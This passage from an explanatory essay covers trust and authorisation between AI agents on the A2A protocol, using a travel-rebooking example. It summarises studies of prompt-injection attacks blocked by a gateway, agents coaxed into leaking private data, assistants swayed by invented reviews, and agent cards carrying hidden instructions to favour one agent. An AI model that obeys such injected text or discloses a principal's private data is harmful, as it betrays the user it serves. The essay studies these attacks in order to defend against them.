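However much an agent discloses, the receiving agent needs a reason to believe it. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it. On A2A, a travel agent's statement "I earn no commission" is cheap talk. The travel agent benefits from being believed whether or not it earns commission, so the statement gives the assistant no evidence either way.

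According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk, when one side gains whatever the other loses, communication makes neither side better off than silence. The lecture credits Thomas Schelling with noticing, in 1960, that cheap talk has different effects when interests agree and when they conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the cases in between, where interests partly agree. The Lisbon example is one of these, because the travel agent wants the employee to get a suitable flight but would prefer a slightly more expensive one.

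In their model, a sender knows a fact $t$ and the receiver does not. The receiver reads the sender's message and chooses an action $a$. In the version that Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, uses as his leading example, $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the action it would like best:

$$
\text{receiver's loss} = (a - t)^2, \qquad \text{sender's loss} = (a - t - b)^2
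$$

The receiver wants the action to equal $t$, and the sender wants it to be higher by $b$, the bias.

Suppose the assistant has to set a ticket budget between 200 and 600 euros. The travel agent knows which seats are left, so it knows which budget would be best for the employee. Because of its commission, it would like the budget to be 40 euros higher than that. On a scale where 0 is 200 euros and 1 is 600 euros, this difference makes $b$ equal to 0.1.

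The travel agent cannot credibly report an exact figure. It would add 40 euros if the assistant believed whatever it read, and 80 if the assistant subtracted 40 to compensate. It can credibly choose between two vague messages, "low" when $t$ is below some cutoff $c$ and "high" when $t$ is above it. The assistant's best response is the midpoint of the range each message covers, which is $c/2$ for "low" and $(1+c)/2$ for "high".

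The cutoff has to be the point at which the travel agent does not mind which message it sends. Its preferred budget there, $c + b$, must therefore lie exactly halfway between the two responses:

$$
c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{c}{2}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b
$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, or 320 euros. The assistant sets a budget of 260 euros after "low" and 460 after "high". If the employee's best budget is 300 euros, the travel agent prefers 340, which is closer to 260 than to 460, so it reports "low". If her best budget is 340, it prefers 380, which is closer to 460, so it reports "high". The travel agent has no reason to lie in either case, but the assistant learns only whether her best budget is above or below 320 euros.

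A third message would not work. If two neighbouring ranges have lengths $\ell$ and $\ell'$, the point halfway between their middles lies $(\ell' - \ell)/4$ above the cutoff between them. That distance must equal $b$, so each range must be longer than the one below it by $4b$. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have lengths of $\ell$, $\ell + 0.4$ and $\ell + 0.8$, which add up to more than 1. In general, $N$ messages are possible only if the bias is below $1/(2N(N-1))$. The limit is about 0.083 for three messages and 0.25 for two. At a bias of 0.25, which is 100 euros here, the cutoff falls to zero, so "low" covers nothing and no message from the travel agent is informative.

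The high range is longer because the travel agent has an incentive to exaggerate upwards. Recommending a cheap ticket goes against the travel agent's own interest, so the assistant can take that recommendation more literally.

Even when two messages are possible, there is another equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own) where the travel agent writes anything and the assistant ignores it. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender learns $t$, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrects Crawford and Sobel's proof that the equilibria take the form of ranges, and the theorem still holds.

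An audience can reduce the number of messages a sender can credibly send. In one example in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), a witness to the conversation does this by raising the sender's effective bias.

The model leaves out reputation and penalties. If the travel agent must compensate the employee for false statements, it has less reason to make them, and the assistant has more reason to believe what it says. The model also assumes that the receiver knows the size of the bias, which the assistant does not know unless someone tells it about the commission.

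### Language models in the sender's place

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the sender's position. Each model received the fact, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote one message. The study collected 39,569 messages at biases from 0 to 0.12 and measured how much each set of messages revealed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it often did not follow the required format.

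| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. They typically took the true figure, added their bias and reported the sum. Whether the instructions stressed honesty or payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

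Some of the models were capable of strategy, so inability does not fully explain this result. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The formula is standard, so the successful models may have remembered it rather than worked it out.

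This experiment does not show that language-model agents are honest advisers. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned from past messages how much each sender exaggerated, and it subtracted that amount. Vagueness would only have left the sender worse off. Hasani Balyani and colleagues stress that they did not test a setting in which vagueness benefits the sender.

Still, the finding strengthens the case for disclosing commissions. A travel agent that adds 40 euros to every figure does no damage if the assistant knows to subtract 40 euros. But if the assistant has never dealt with the travel agent and doesn't know about the commission, the employee's budget will be 40 euros too high.

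### Disclosure that the other side can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a kind of game that has a very different result. In this game, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1981, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses.

Suppose four travel agents earn commissions of 0%, 4%, 8% and 12%, and each can show the assistant a contract signed by the airline. If all four stay silent, the assistant assumes the average, 6%. The agents on 0% and 4% look worse than they are, so they show their contracts. The assistant now assumes that a silent agent earns 10%, the average of the remaining two, so the agent on 8% shows its contract too. The agent on 12% gains nothing by showing its contract, but the assistant can infer its commission because it is the only one still silent.

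The argument holds only if the assistant knows that every travel agent could easily have produced proof. The assistant cannot assume this on A2A today because agent cards have no field for commissions. If there were a standard field backed by evidence, an agent that left it blank would look suspicious, even if the field were optional. Ensuring that the evidence is genuine is a separate problem.

The same pressure can work against the employee. If travellers can prove their budgets are small by showing their firms' travel policies, a seller may assume that anyone who shows nothing has a large budget. *From Design to Disclosure* finds that, in some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence is worse off than if it could not. A protocol that makes sellers' commissions easy to prove should therefore not automatically do the same for buyers' budget limits.

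Sharing limits can still help in some negotiations. Suppose the employee would pay up to 600 euros and the travel agent would accept as little as 500. Both would gain from a deal at 550, but neither wants to reveal its limit first, and each may hold out for a better price until the seat is gone. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied agents that can disclose private information conditionally. For example, the assistant's program could reveal the 600-euro limit only to a program that is committed to revealing its own limit and splitting the difference.

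To rely on such a condition, each side needs to know what the other's program will do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Revealing it would also conflict with A2A's treatment of the remote agent as a closed box, and reading the code around a language model does not show how the model will respond. A neutral intermediary could instead collect both limits and announce a price only if they overlap. Neither side would need to see the other's code, but each could still misstate its limit. If the employee's assistant reported 520 euros instead of 600, the price would fall from 550 to 510.

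### What happened in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents bought meals or contractors' services from agents representing businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. At first, the business agents did not know what customers wanted or could spend, and the assistants did not know which businesses had what their customers required, such as outdoor seating. They had to find out by asking. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the requested items to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The researchers subtracted what customers paid from the value of their purchases and added up the results.

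When given the three best-matching businesses to choose from, assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total and beat a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. When assistants had to search for themselves, those running on the leading commercial models still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest suitable menu without knowing about seating or parking. Exchanging basic facts about needs and offers evidently helps. But the experiments did not vary how much the agents disclosed, so they cannot show whether also revealing purposes or budgets would have helped or hurt customers.

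The results suggest that disclosure may not help an assistant that does not compare offers. Agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. In its least biased result, GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. A travel agent could declare its full commission without losing the sale if the assistant bought before a second offer arrived. Customers' gains also fell when searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

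False claims also influenced some assistants. When the researchers gave certain businesses invented awards and customer reviews, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent those businesses more money, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. In the theory of cheap talk, the receiver discounts claims that a sender can make just as easily when they are false, but GPT-4o and the two open models did not discount them enough.

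### Private information that leaks in conversation

An assistant may also disclose far more than its principal would want. In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) tested this with assistants that could read a user's emails, calendar, and financial and medical records while arranging travel, insurance or a house purchase. Each assistant dealt with another agent that offered real options from a catalogue but also tried to extract private details, always with a plausible reason. For instance, it might ask about a buyer's retirement plans, saying they would help it find a suitable house. The benchmark has 12 invented users and 611 such attempts. GPT-5 judged whether the assistant's messages contained the private text.

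These are the results for travel planning, where coverage is the share of the required parts of the trip that the assistant arranged:

| Assistant's model | Attempts that extracted private data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 83% |

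Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. This is broadly right, but an assistant can be useful without leaking as much as GPT-5 did. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4 arranged almost as much of each trip as GPT-5 and leaked in response to far fewer attempts. The other agent was hostile in every conversation, so the percentages do not show how often assistants leak in ordinary conversations. The models are also at least a year old.

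Gomaa and colleagues sorted data into three groups: data unrelated to the task, data related to it but unnecessary to share, and data that the other agent needs in a less detailed form. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the assistant, attempts to extract unrelated data succeeded 58% of the time in insurance and 72% in house buying. Attempts to extract data from the third group succeeded more often, at 94% and 91%. In one case, a house seller's agent needed to know that the buyers wanted a guest room for family visits, but it asked for more details to try to find out that one partner's parents came every month from Vancouver.

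The rule "disclose only what the task needs" is therefore hard for a language model to follow, because following it often means choosing how much detail to give. The employee's assistant should tell the travel agent that she has a fixed appointment at 14:00, but not whom she is meeting or why. These results also weaken the case for having an assistant explain its principal's purpose freely, since a travel agent that may ask "why?" can follow up with further questions.

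Some of the protection could come from outside the model. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) proposes firewalls between agents and uses ConVerse to evaluate them. A task card could make this filtering easier. If the card has one field for the latest arrival time and another for a one-line purpose, a simple program can check each field before the assistant sends the card. A free conversation would be much harder to check, because a private detail can appear in any sentence.

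## Linking a declared goal to a principal's authority

A task card that reveals the right amount may still not come from the person it names. When the travel agent receives a request to move the employee's Thursday flight, it needs to check who is calling, whom the caller represents, and whether that person authorised this goal. The caller may be developer A's assistant but have no connection with this employee. Or it may work for her but request a change she never asked for, because it misread an email or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in one.

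### What a login establishes

If the assistant logs in with a key that developer B issued to developer A, the key identifies only the caller to the travel agent, so the message could name any employee.

OAuth, the usual web standard for letting one program use an account on someone's behalf, also covers whom the caller represents. The employee signs in at developer B and agrees that the assistant may use her account. The assistant then receives a token, which it sends with each request. An addition to OAuth called Token Exchange can record a whole chain of agents. If the travel agent hands the job to a specialist booking agent, the specialist's token might contain this:

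```json
{
  "sub": "employee",
  "scope": "bookings.read bookings.change",
  "act": {
    "sub": "specialist-booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "b-travel-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "a-assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The top line names the person, and each `act` names an agent acting for her, with the latest first. The token permits changes to her bookings, but it would look the same if she wanted her Thursday flight moved, her December holiday moved, or nothing moved at all. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also points out that these mechanisms record a chain without reducing the permission at each step, and that the permission does not depend on what an agent has already done.

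Payment companies have the same problem. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, says that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need information on what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

### Mandates in AP2

AP2, the payment protocol mentioned earlier for its A2A extension, is designed to show that a person authorised a particular purchase. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. The mandates' names have changed since AP2 launched in 2025, when PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* described intent, cart and payment mandates. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for the money. Either can be open,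 setting limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or closed, approving one specific purchase.

If the employee is available once the assistant has found a flight, she approves closed mandates herself. If she wants it to buy without her, the process is longer:

1. The assistant drafts open mandates and repeats back to her what it thinks it should buy.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on predictable code without a language model, shows her the draft. She confirms it, for example with a fingerprint.
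3. The trusted surface produces the signed mandates. They include the assistant's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
4. The assistant chooses a flight, and the seller sends it a signed description of the order.
5. The assistant signs closed mandates for that order with its own key and presents them together with the open ones.
6. The seller checks the order against the checkout mandate, and the payment companies check the payment mandate. The assistant receives signed receipts.

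The seller also needs a reason to trust the signature from the trusted surface. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the employee a digital credential, and the seller trusts that issuer. In the other, the seller trusts developer A, which signs with its own key after its screen gets her consent. The signature then proves only that developer A vouches for her consent. Developer A must keep the key out of the assistant's reach so that a confused assistant can't sign with it, but this doesn't protect the seller if developer A itself is careless.

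Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is developing payment specifications from it. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework for representing consent as evidence. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a test in which an agent used Verifiable Intent to buy a consumer a cup of coffee and left a record of what the consumer had authorised. The companies announced the test themselves, and one successful purchase shows that the technology runs but is little evidence of whether it prevents mistakes.

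### The rebooking with a 600-euro limit

Suppose the assistant is the buyer and the travel agent sells it the new ticket. The employee's open payment mandate could look like this, with placeholders for the key and the hash (a short fingerprint of a document that changes if anyone alters the document):

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
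      "currency": "EUR",
      "max": 60000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "b-travel", "name": "B Travel Agent" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "HASH_OF_OPEN_CHECKOUT_MANDATE"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "PUBLIC_KEY_OF_THE_ASSISTANT" },
  "iat": 1794819600,
  "exp": 1794916800
}
```

The last two numbers make the mandate valid from Monday at 09:00 to Tuesday at 12:00. The €600 limit is written as 60000 because AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines this field in cents. A short example on the same page contradicts that definition by giving a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example and wrote 600 would authorise only €6.

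The flight itself belongs in the checkout mandate. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of limit, a list of permitted sellers and a list of acceptable items. The assistant therefore has to turn "arrive by 12:30 in the same cabin" into a list of tickets:

```json
{
  "type": "checkout.line_items",
  "items": [
    {
      "id": "thursday-flight",
      "acceptable_items": [
        { "id": "LIS-1035-ECO", "title": "Lands 10:35, economy" },
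        { "id": "LIS-1150-ECO", "title": "Lands 11:50, economy" }
      ],
      "quantity": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open checkout mandate as capturing the user's constraints and goals, but the one the employee signed is closer to a list of permitted purchases. If an airline adds a flight that lands at 12:10, the assistant can't buy it under this mandate, even though it would suit her.

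A developer could define a new type of constraint for arrival times, with its own fields and test. A seller that did not recognise the new type would have to reject the purchase, because AP2 treats every unknown constraint as failed. This is safer than A2A's approach to optional extensions, which a remote agent may ignore. After a rejection, the assistant can still ask the employee to approve the exact order.

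Splitting the mandates also helps the assistant bargain. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money, so the travel agent can set its fee without seeing the 600-euro limit, provided the assistant doesn't reveal it in its messages. This protection is weaker if the travel agent processes its own payments, which AP2 allows.

### What the seller can prove later

If the employee complains about the 11:50 flight, the travel agent can produce its signed order, the open and closed checkout mandates, and the receipt. These show that the assistant accepted this order, that the flight was on the approved list, and who vouched for the employee's consent. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping protocol, accordingly describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. The records do not show whether the assistant had understood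 the employee. AP2 also does not specify how a dispute process should use the records or how long anyone must keep them.

Reuse is harder to control. An agent must not present another open mandate until a receipt shows that the seller rejected the previous one. This rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, although AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. Limits that span several purchases also require someone to keep track of those purchases. EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, has proposed shared "Intent Services" where participants could register a consumer's authorised intent and look it up before, during and after a transaction.

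Neither mandate would have prevented the cancellation of the employee's Friday flight in the earlier example, because AP2 limits what an agent buys and doesn't cover cancellations. The new ticket could be on the approved list, and the 540 euros that the travel agent charged her is within the limit.

### Authority that can only narrow

Version 0.2 of AP2 also does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. Muruaga's design does cover delegation, and it applies to actions of every kind. A signed envelope accompanies the job and contains the current agent's scope, which has four parts: permitted resources $R$, permitted types of action $A$, permitted classes of data $D$, and forbidden pairs of actions $X$. When an agent delegates, software outside the agents combines its scope with the scope that the next agent's role allows:

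$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{next}} &= R_{\text{current}} \cap R_{\text{role}}\\
A_{\text{next}} &= A_{\text{current}} \cap A_{\text{role}}\\
D_{\text{next}} &= D_{\text{current}} \cap D_{\text{role}}\\
X_{\text{next}} &= X_{\text{current}} \cup X_{\text{role}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Permissions survive only if both scopes contain them, while prohibitions accumulate. If the travel agent delegates to the specialist, the result might be:

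| | Travel agent's scope | Specialist's role | Specialist's scope for this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Her flights and hotel | Any flights | Her flights |
| Actions | Search, hold, change, cancel, buy | Search, hold, change, buy, refund | Search, hold, change, buy |
| Data | Itinerary, passport | Itinerary | Itinerary |
| Forbidden pairs | Cancel and buy | Read itinerary and post publicly | Both pairs |

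The specialist cannot issue refunds on this job, although its role normally includes them, because the travel agent had no such permission to pass on. The envelope also limits the length of the chain and the number of irreversible actions, among other things, and delegation can lower these limits but not raise them. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one agent to the next, but it can stay the same size if the specialist's role permits everything the travel agent may do.

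The ban on combining "cancel" and "buy" would have protected the Friday flight. It would also block an honest rebooking if the airline requires the agent to cancel the old ticket and buy a new one. To allow this, the designer would have to make "replace a ticket" a separate type of action, so the choice of categories matters as much as the rule.

A larger obstacle arises when the agents belong to different companies. Muruaga assumes that every action passes through a gateway that attackers cannot compromise. One company can arrange this for its own agents, but developer B's travel agent reaches airlines over connections that don't pass through developer A's gateway. The two developers would have to trust each other's gateways, or the airline would have to check the envelope itself.

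### The intent of a session

Scope determines what an agent may do in general. To connect it with a declared goal, Muruaga adds a "session intent", which whoever starts the session writes before the work begins. For the Lisbon trip, with made-up field names, it could be:

```yaml
objective: "Move the Thursday flight so that she lands in Lisbon by 12:30"
permitted_resources:
  - "flights/2026-11-19/*"
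  - "bookings/thursday-outbound"
permitted_actions: [search, hold, change]
prohibited_resources:
  - "bookings/friday-return"
action_resource_map:
  search: ["flights/2026-11-19/*"]
  hold: ["flights/2026-11-19/*"]
  change: ["bookings/thursday-outbound"]
mode: strict
```

The gateway checks the prohibitions first, and they override every permission. The optional map makes the permissions more precise. For example, it can let the agent hold a seat on any Thursday flight but change only one booking. In strict mode, the gateway blocks any action outside the intent. In warn and audit modes, it lets the action through, but warn mode logs it in more detail and audit mode flags the deviation. The agent cannot change the mode.

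Suppose the employee has given the travel agent standing permission to change any of her bookings. While working on the Lisbon job, it also rebooks her December flight to Madrid with the airline that pays it commission. The agent has identified itself correctly, it represents her, and its scope permits the change. But the December booking matches nothing in the session intent, so strict mode blocks the change. The other two modes allow the change and log it, which helps only if someone reads the log while the change can still be reversed.

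Here the gateway matches actions against lists, which are an imperfect guide to what is relevant. In the earlier example of a Thursday airport strike, this intent would stop the travel agent from searching Wednesday's flights but allow it to hold ten Thursday seats for no reason.

A very broad goal causes the opposite problem. Suppose the employee signs "Take care of my travel", and the assistant translates this into an intent covering all her bookings and every action in the travel agent's scope. Her authorisation is genuine, but the intent excludes nothing. If the scope covers five actions on four bookings, all 20 combinations remain available, including the change to the December flight. Muruaga proves that an intent can never permit more than the scope does, but this still allows an intent that permits exactly as much. A gateway could catch such cases by counting how many combinations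 an intent removes and requesting a narrower goal when it removes none.

A broad intent can weaken existing protection. In Muruaga's design, an intent that explicitly authorises both actions in a forbidden pair lifts the ban on combining them. If the intent "Take care of my travel" lists both "cancel" and "buy", the rule that protected the employee's Friday flight no longer applies. Bans on longer sequences of actions stay in force whatever the intent permits.

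### How the design performed in tests

Muruaga's hardest test simulates an attacker who already controls the model. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with mock office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The test software inserts the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step in each of 609 combinations of a task and an attack.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the design | Succeeded with it |
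|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Forbidding certain combinations of actions stopped most of the attacks in the top row, and the session intent accounts for most of the improvement in the other two rows. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of them used a type of action that the user's own task needed, such as creating a calendar event, which makes them milder cases of the overly broad goal. The other four succeeded because nobody had forbidden the combination of reading and deleting.

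On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the design blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks that caused direct harm succeeded. Those attacks needed only one permitted action with harmful details, and Muruaga leaves checking those details to other tools. The gateway would let the travel agent pay either 480 or 750 euros, whereas AP2's payment mandate would catch the difference. The results also depend heavily on complete rules. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded.

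The protection reduced the share of users' tasks that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed, by 13.9 percentage points with every check enforced and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve risky actions. Travel tasks were affected least, with completion falling from 59.8% to 55.7% under full enforcement and reaching 60.0% with approvals.

All the benchmarks are synthetic, and each domain needed its own rules and keywords to interpret the user's intent. The tests therefore do not show whether an ordinary traveller, or her assistant, would write a usable intent. Muruaga also designed the adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the system. One attack succeeded by splitting a forbidden combination across two sessions, because the record of past actions resets each session. Another 99 tests, covering chains of up to eight steps, gave the expected results, but they checked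 only whether the program follows its own rules and did not involve companies with separate gateways.

### Whether a signature shows understanding

Suppose the ticket for the 11:50 arrival is non-refundable, and on Wednesday the client postpones the meeting by a week. The employee, who approved a list that included "Lands 11:50, economy", loses 480 euros. Her signature proves that she accepted those words, but not that she understood what would happen if her plans changed. Mandates make this problem worse in one respect, because her own assistant drafted the words and she has good reason to trust it.

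Signatures on paper have the same weakness, because people sign contracts they do not fully understand. Businesses still find signatures useful because they help settle who bears a loss, but that helps the seller more than the employee.

In AP2, the agent repeats the task back to the user before she approves it. She could then catch a wrong date, but she wouldn't learn of the refund rule unless the agent mentioned it. AP2 also lets a merchant bring the user back in when a request is too vague to fulfil safely, though the merchant has little reason to do so when the request is clear and the ticket is expensive.

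Putting the consequences into the text she signs would help more. The sample order in AP2's checkout documentation includes the seller's return policy, so a screen could show "no refund" beside the price when she approves a closed mandate. This isn't possible with an open mandate because the order does not exist yet. Either the assistant would have to list only refundable tickets, or a developer would have to define a constraint for them.

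The limits in a mandate also protect her whether or not she understood the consequences. She can lose at most 600 euros, on one ticket, before Tuesday noon. These limits are probably the best answer to the objection when the harm is financial, but they don't prevent a missed meeting or a lost flight home. An assistant could therefore rely on an open mandate for cheap or reversible steps and ask for fresh approval for steps that are expensive and irreversible. If it asked about every step, she would soon start approving requests without reading them.

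## Whether an agent card can be believed

The employee's approval does little good if her assistant hands the job to the wrong travel agent. Before the assistant sends its first message, it can judge the travel agent only by its agent card. Either developer B wrote that card about its own product, or someone else wrote it in developer B's name. A signature can help distinguish these cases, but it can't show whether developer B's description is accurate.

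### Signing and checking a card

A2A lets developers sign their cards but does not require it. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 fixed the exact procedure, which combines two existing standards, JSON Web Signature and the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. Developer B would sign its card in four steps:

1. It takes the card without the `signatures` field and removes certain fields that hold only default values, such as empty text.
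2. It rewrites the rest in a canonical form, with the field names in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that the same content always gives the same string of characters.
3. It signs this string with a private key that only developer B holds.
4. It adds the signature to the card, together with a short header.

The header might contain:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "key-1",
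  "jku": "https://travel.example.com/jwks.json"
}
```

Here `alg` is the signing method, `kid` identifies the key, and `jku` is the web address where clients can fetch the matching public key. The assistant repeats steps 1 and 2 on the card it received, fetches the public key and checks the signature against the resulting string. Both sides must follow the rules exactly, because if the assistant's software fails to remove an empty field, it builds a different string and rejects a genuine card.

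The test fails if anyone has changed the card's content since developer B signed it. This protects against "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work. An encrypted web connection protects a card only while it travels between computers. AG2's *card signing*, a guide for users of an agent-building framework, points out that a signature stays with the card after a client stores it or a registry passes it on.

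A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the card, but not who that holder is. An impostor could create a new key, sign a card with the name "B Travel Agent" and put its own web address in `jku`, and the signature would still be valid. The assistant needs some other reason to connect the key with developer B, such as a contract between the two developers or a list of approved suppliers that the employee's firm maintains. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's article, lists what the client's operator has to decide: which signers to accept, where to get their keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card.

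Even checking the right web address may not expose a forged card. An attacker who takes over developer B's website could replace both the card and the public key. An assistant that fetches the key each time would accept the forgery, but one that had stored the old key would notice the change. An attacker could also delete the signature. Since signing is optional, the card would then look like one that an honest developer had never signed. The signature therefore protects an assistant only if the assistant refuses all unsigned cards or already knows that developer B signs its cards.

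None of these checks tests whether the card is true. Developer B could write "We earn no commission" in the description while taking 5% from one airline, and its signature would still be valid. The signature would make it hard for developer B to deny having made the statement, which could help the employee if she later claims compensation, but it doesn't help her assistant choose a travel agent.

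### What 310 public cards contain

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched the open web for agent cards. They requested a card from each of 36.1 million domains taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 310 unique valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. The number of A2A agents in use is probably much higher, because companies also keep agents on private networks and in catalogues, and a validator that requires the version 1.0 fields will discard cards in the older format.

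Two people then read all 310 cards and independently labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of them. All ten disagreements were between "benign" and "suspicious", and they settled these by discussion:

| Label | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 282 | 91.0% |
| Suspicious | 27 | 8.7% |
| Malicious | 1 | 0.3% |

The malicious card belonged to an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies. Its description was mostly ordinary marketing, but it also included an instruction to recommend this agent ahead of others. A language model choosing a supplier might follow that instruction, though a person would skim past it.

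The labels are based only on the text of the cards, because nobody tested what the agents did. A card could therefore be labelled "benign" even if its agent steals data, or "suspicious" even if its agent does everything it advertises. The study's examples of manipulation include performance figures without supporting evidence. A travel agent that truthfully put "94% of rebookings within the client's limits" in its description could therefore attract suspicion, because the card has no standard place for evidence.

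### Ten manipulations in three groups

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the ways to mislead a client through a card into ten types, which fall into three groups:

| Aim | Types of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Influence which agent the client picks | Instructions hidden in the description; exaggerated or unsupported comparisons with rivals; text aimed at the software that screens cards |
| Misrepresent what the agent can do | False or inflated skills; skills that are harmless singly but dangerous together; skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
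| Escape detection | Look-alike or invisible characters; large amounts of irrelevant text; misleading web addresses; missing or contradictory fields |

Ordinary code can find most of the manipulations in the bottom row. It can list invisible characters, measure the length of a description and compare web addresses, and text in a card cannot persuade it to change its verdict. But code cannot easily tell a false skill from a true one, or an improper recommendation from normal advertising. The study's fixed rules rated the cryptocurrency agent's card as suspicious but not malicious.

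The researchers therefore added a language model as a judge. It reads the parts of the card that could influence a client. It has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can change only the verdict. The judge reads at most 6 kilobytes of each card, and more than 95% of the cards they found fit within that limit. A client that relies on such a judge should show its own planning model no more of the card than the judge has read.

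### How well language models judge cards

The study compared nine models as judges. It tested them on 310 real cards, counting the 28 suspicious or malicious ones as untrustworthy, and on 260 invented cards, all of them manipulative.

| Judge | Untrustworthy real cards it caught | Benign real cards it flagged | Invented cards it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 86.5% |
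| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

A judge can catch every bad card by flagging nearly all cards, so the left-hand figures are informative only alongside the false alarms. Phi-4 caught all 28 untrustworthy cards but also flagged almost half of the benign ones.

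Mistral Nemo's results are the strangest, since it caught 27 of the 28 real cards but only about a quarter of the invented ones. Scoring could explain part of the gap, because a judge got no credit for calling a malicious invented card suspicious, whereas either label counted on the real cards. But Mistral Nemo also missed most of the invented cards that it only had to call suspicious, so scoring can't explain the whole gap. A judge's success on the few bad cards that exist today is evidently a poor predictor of how it will handle cards designed to deceive it.

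Detection also depended on the type of manipulation. GPT-5.5 caught all the invented cards with hidden instructions but only 67% of those with missing or contradictory fields, while two cheaper models caught 93% of the latter. Most judges had trouble with unsupported comparisons with rivals. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of these, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57%, and Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo caught 17%. The one malicious card on the open web made this type of comparison, which is also the manipulation an otherwise honest business has most reason to try.

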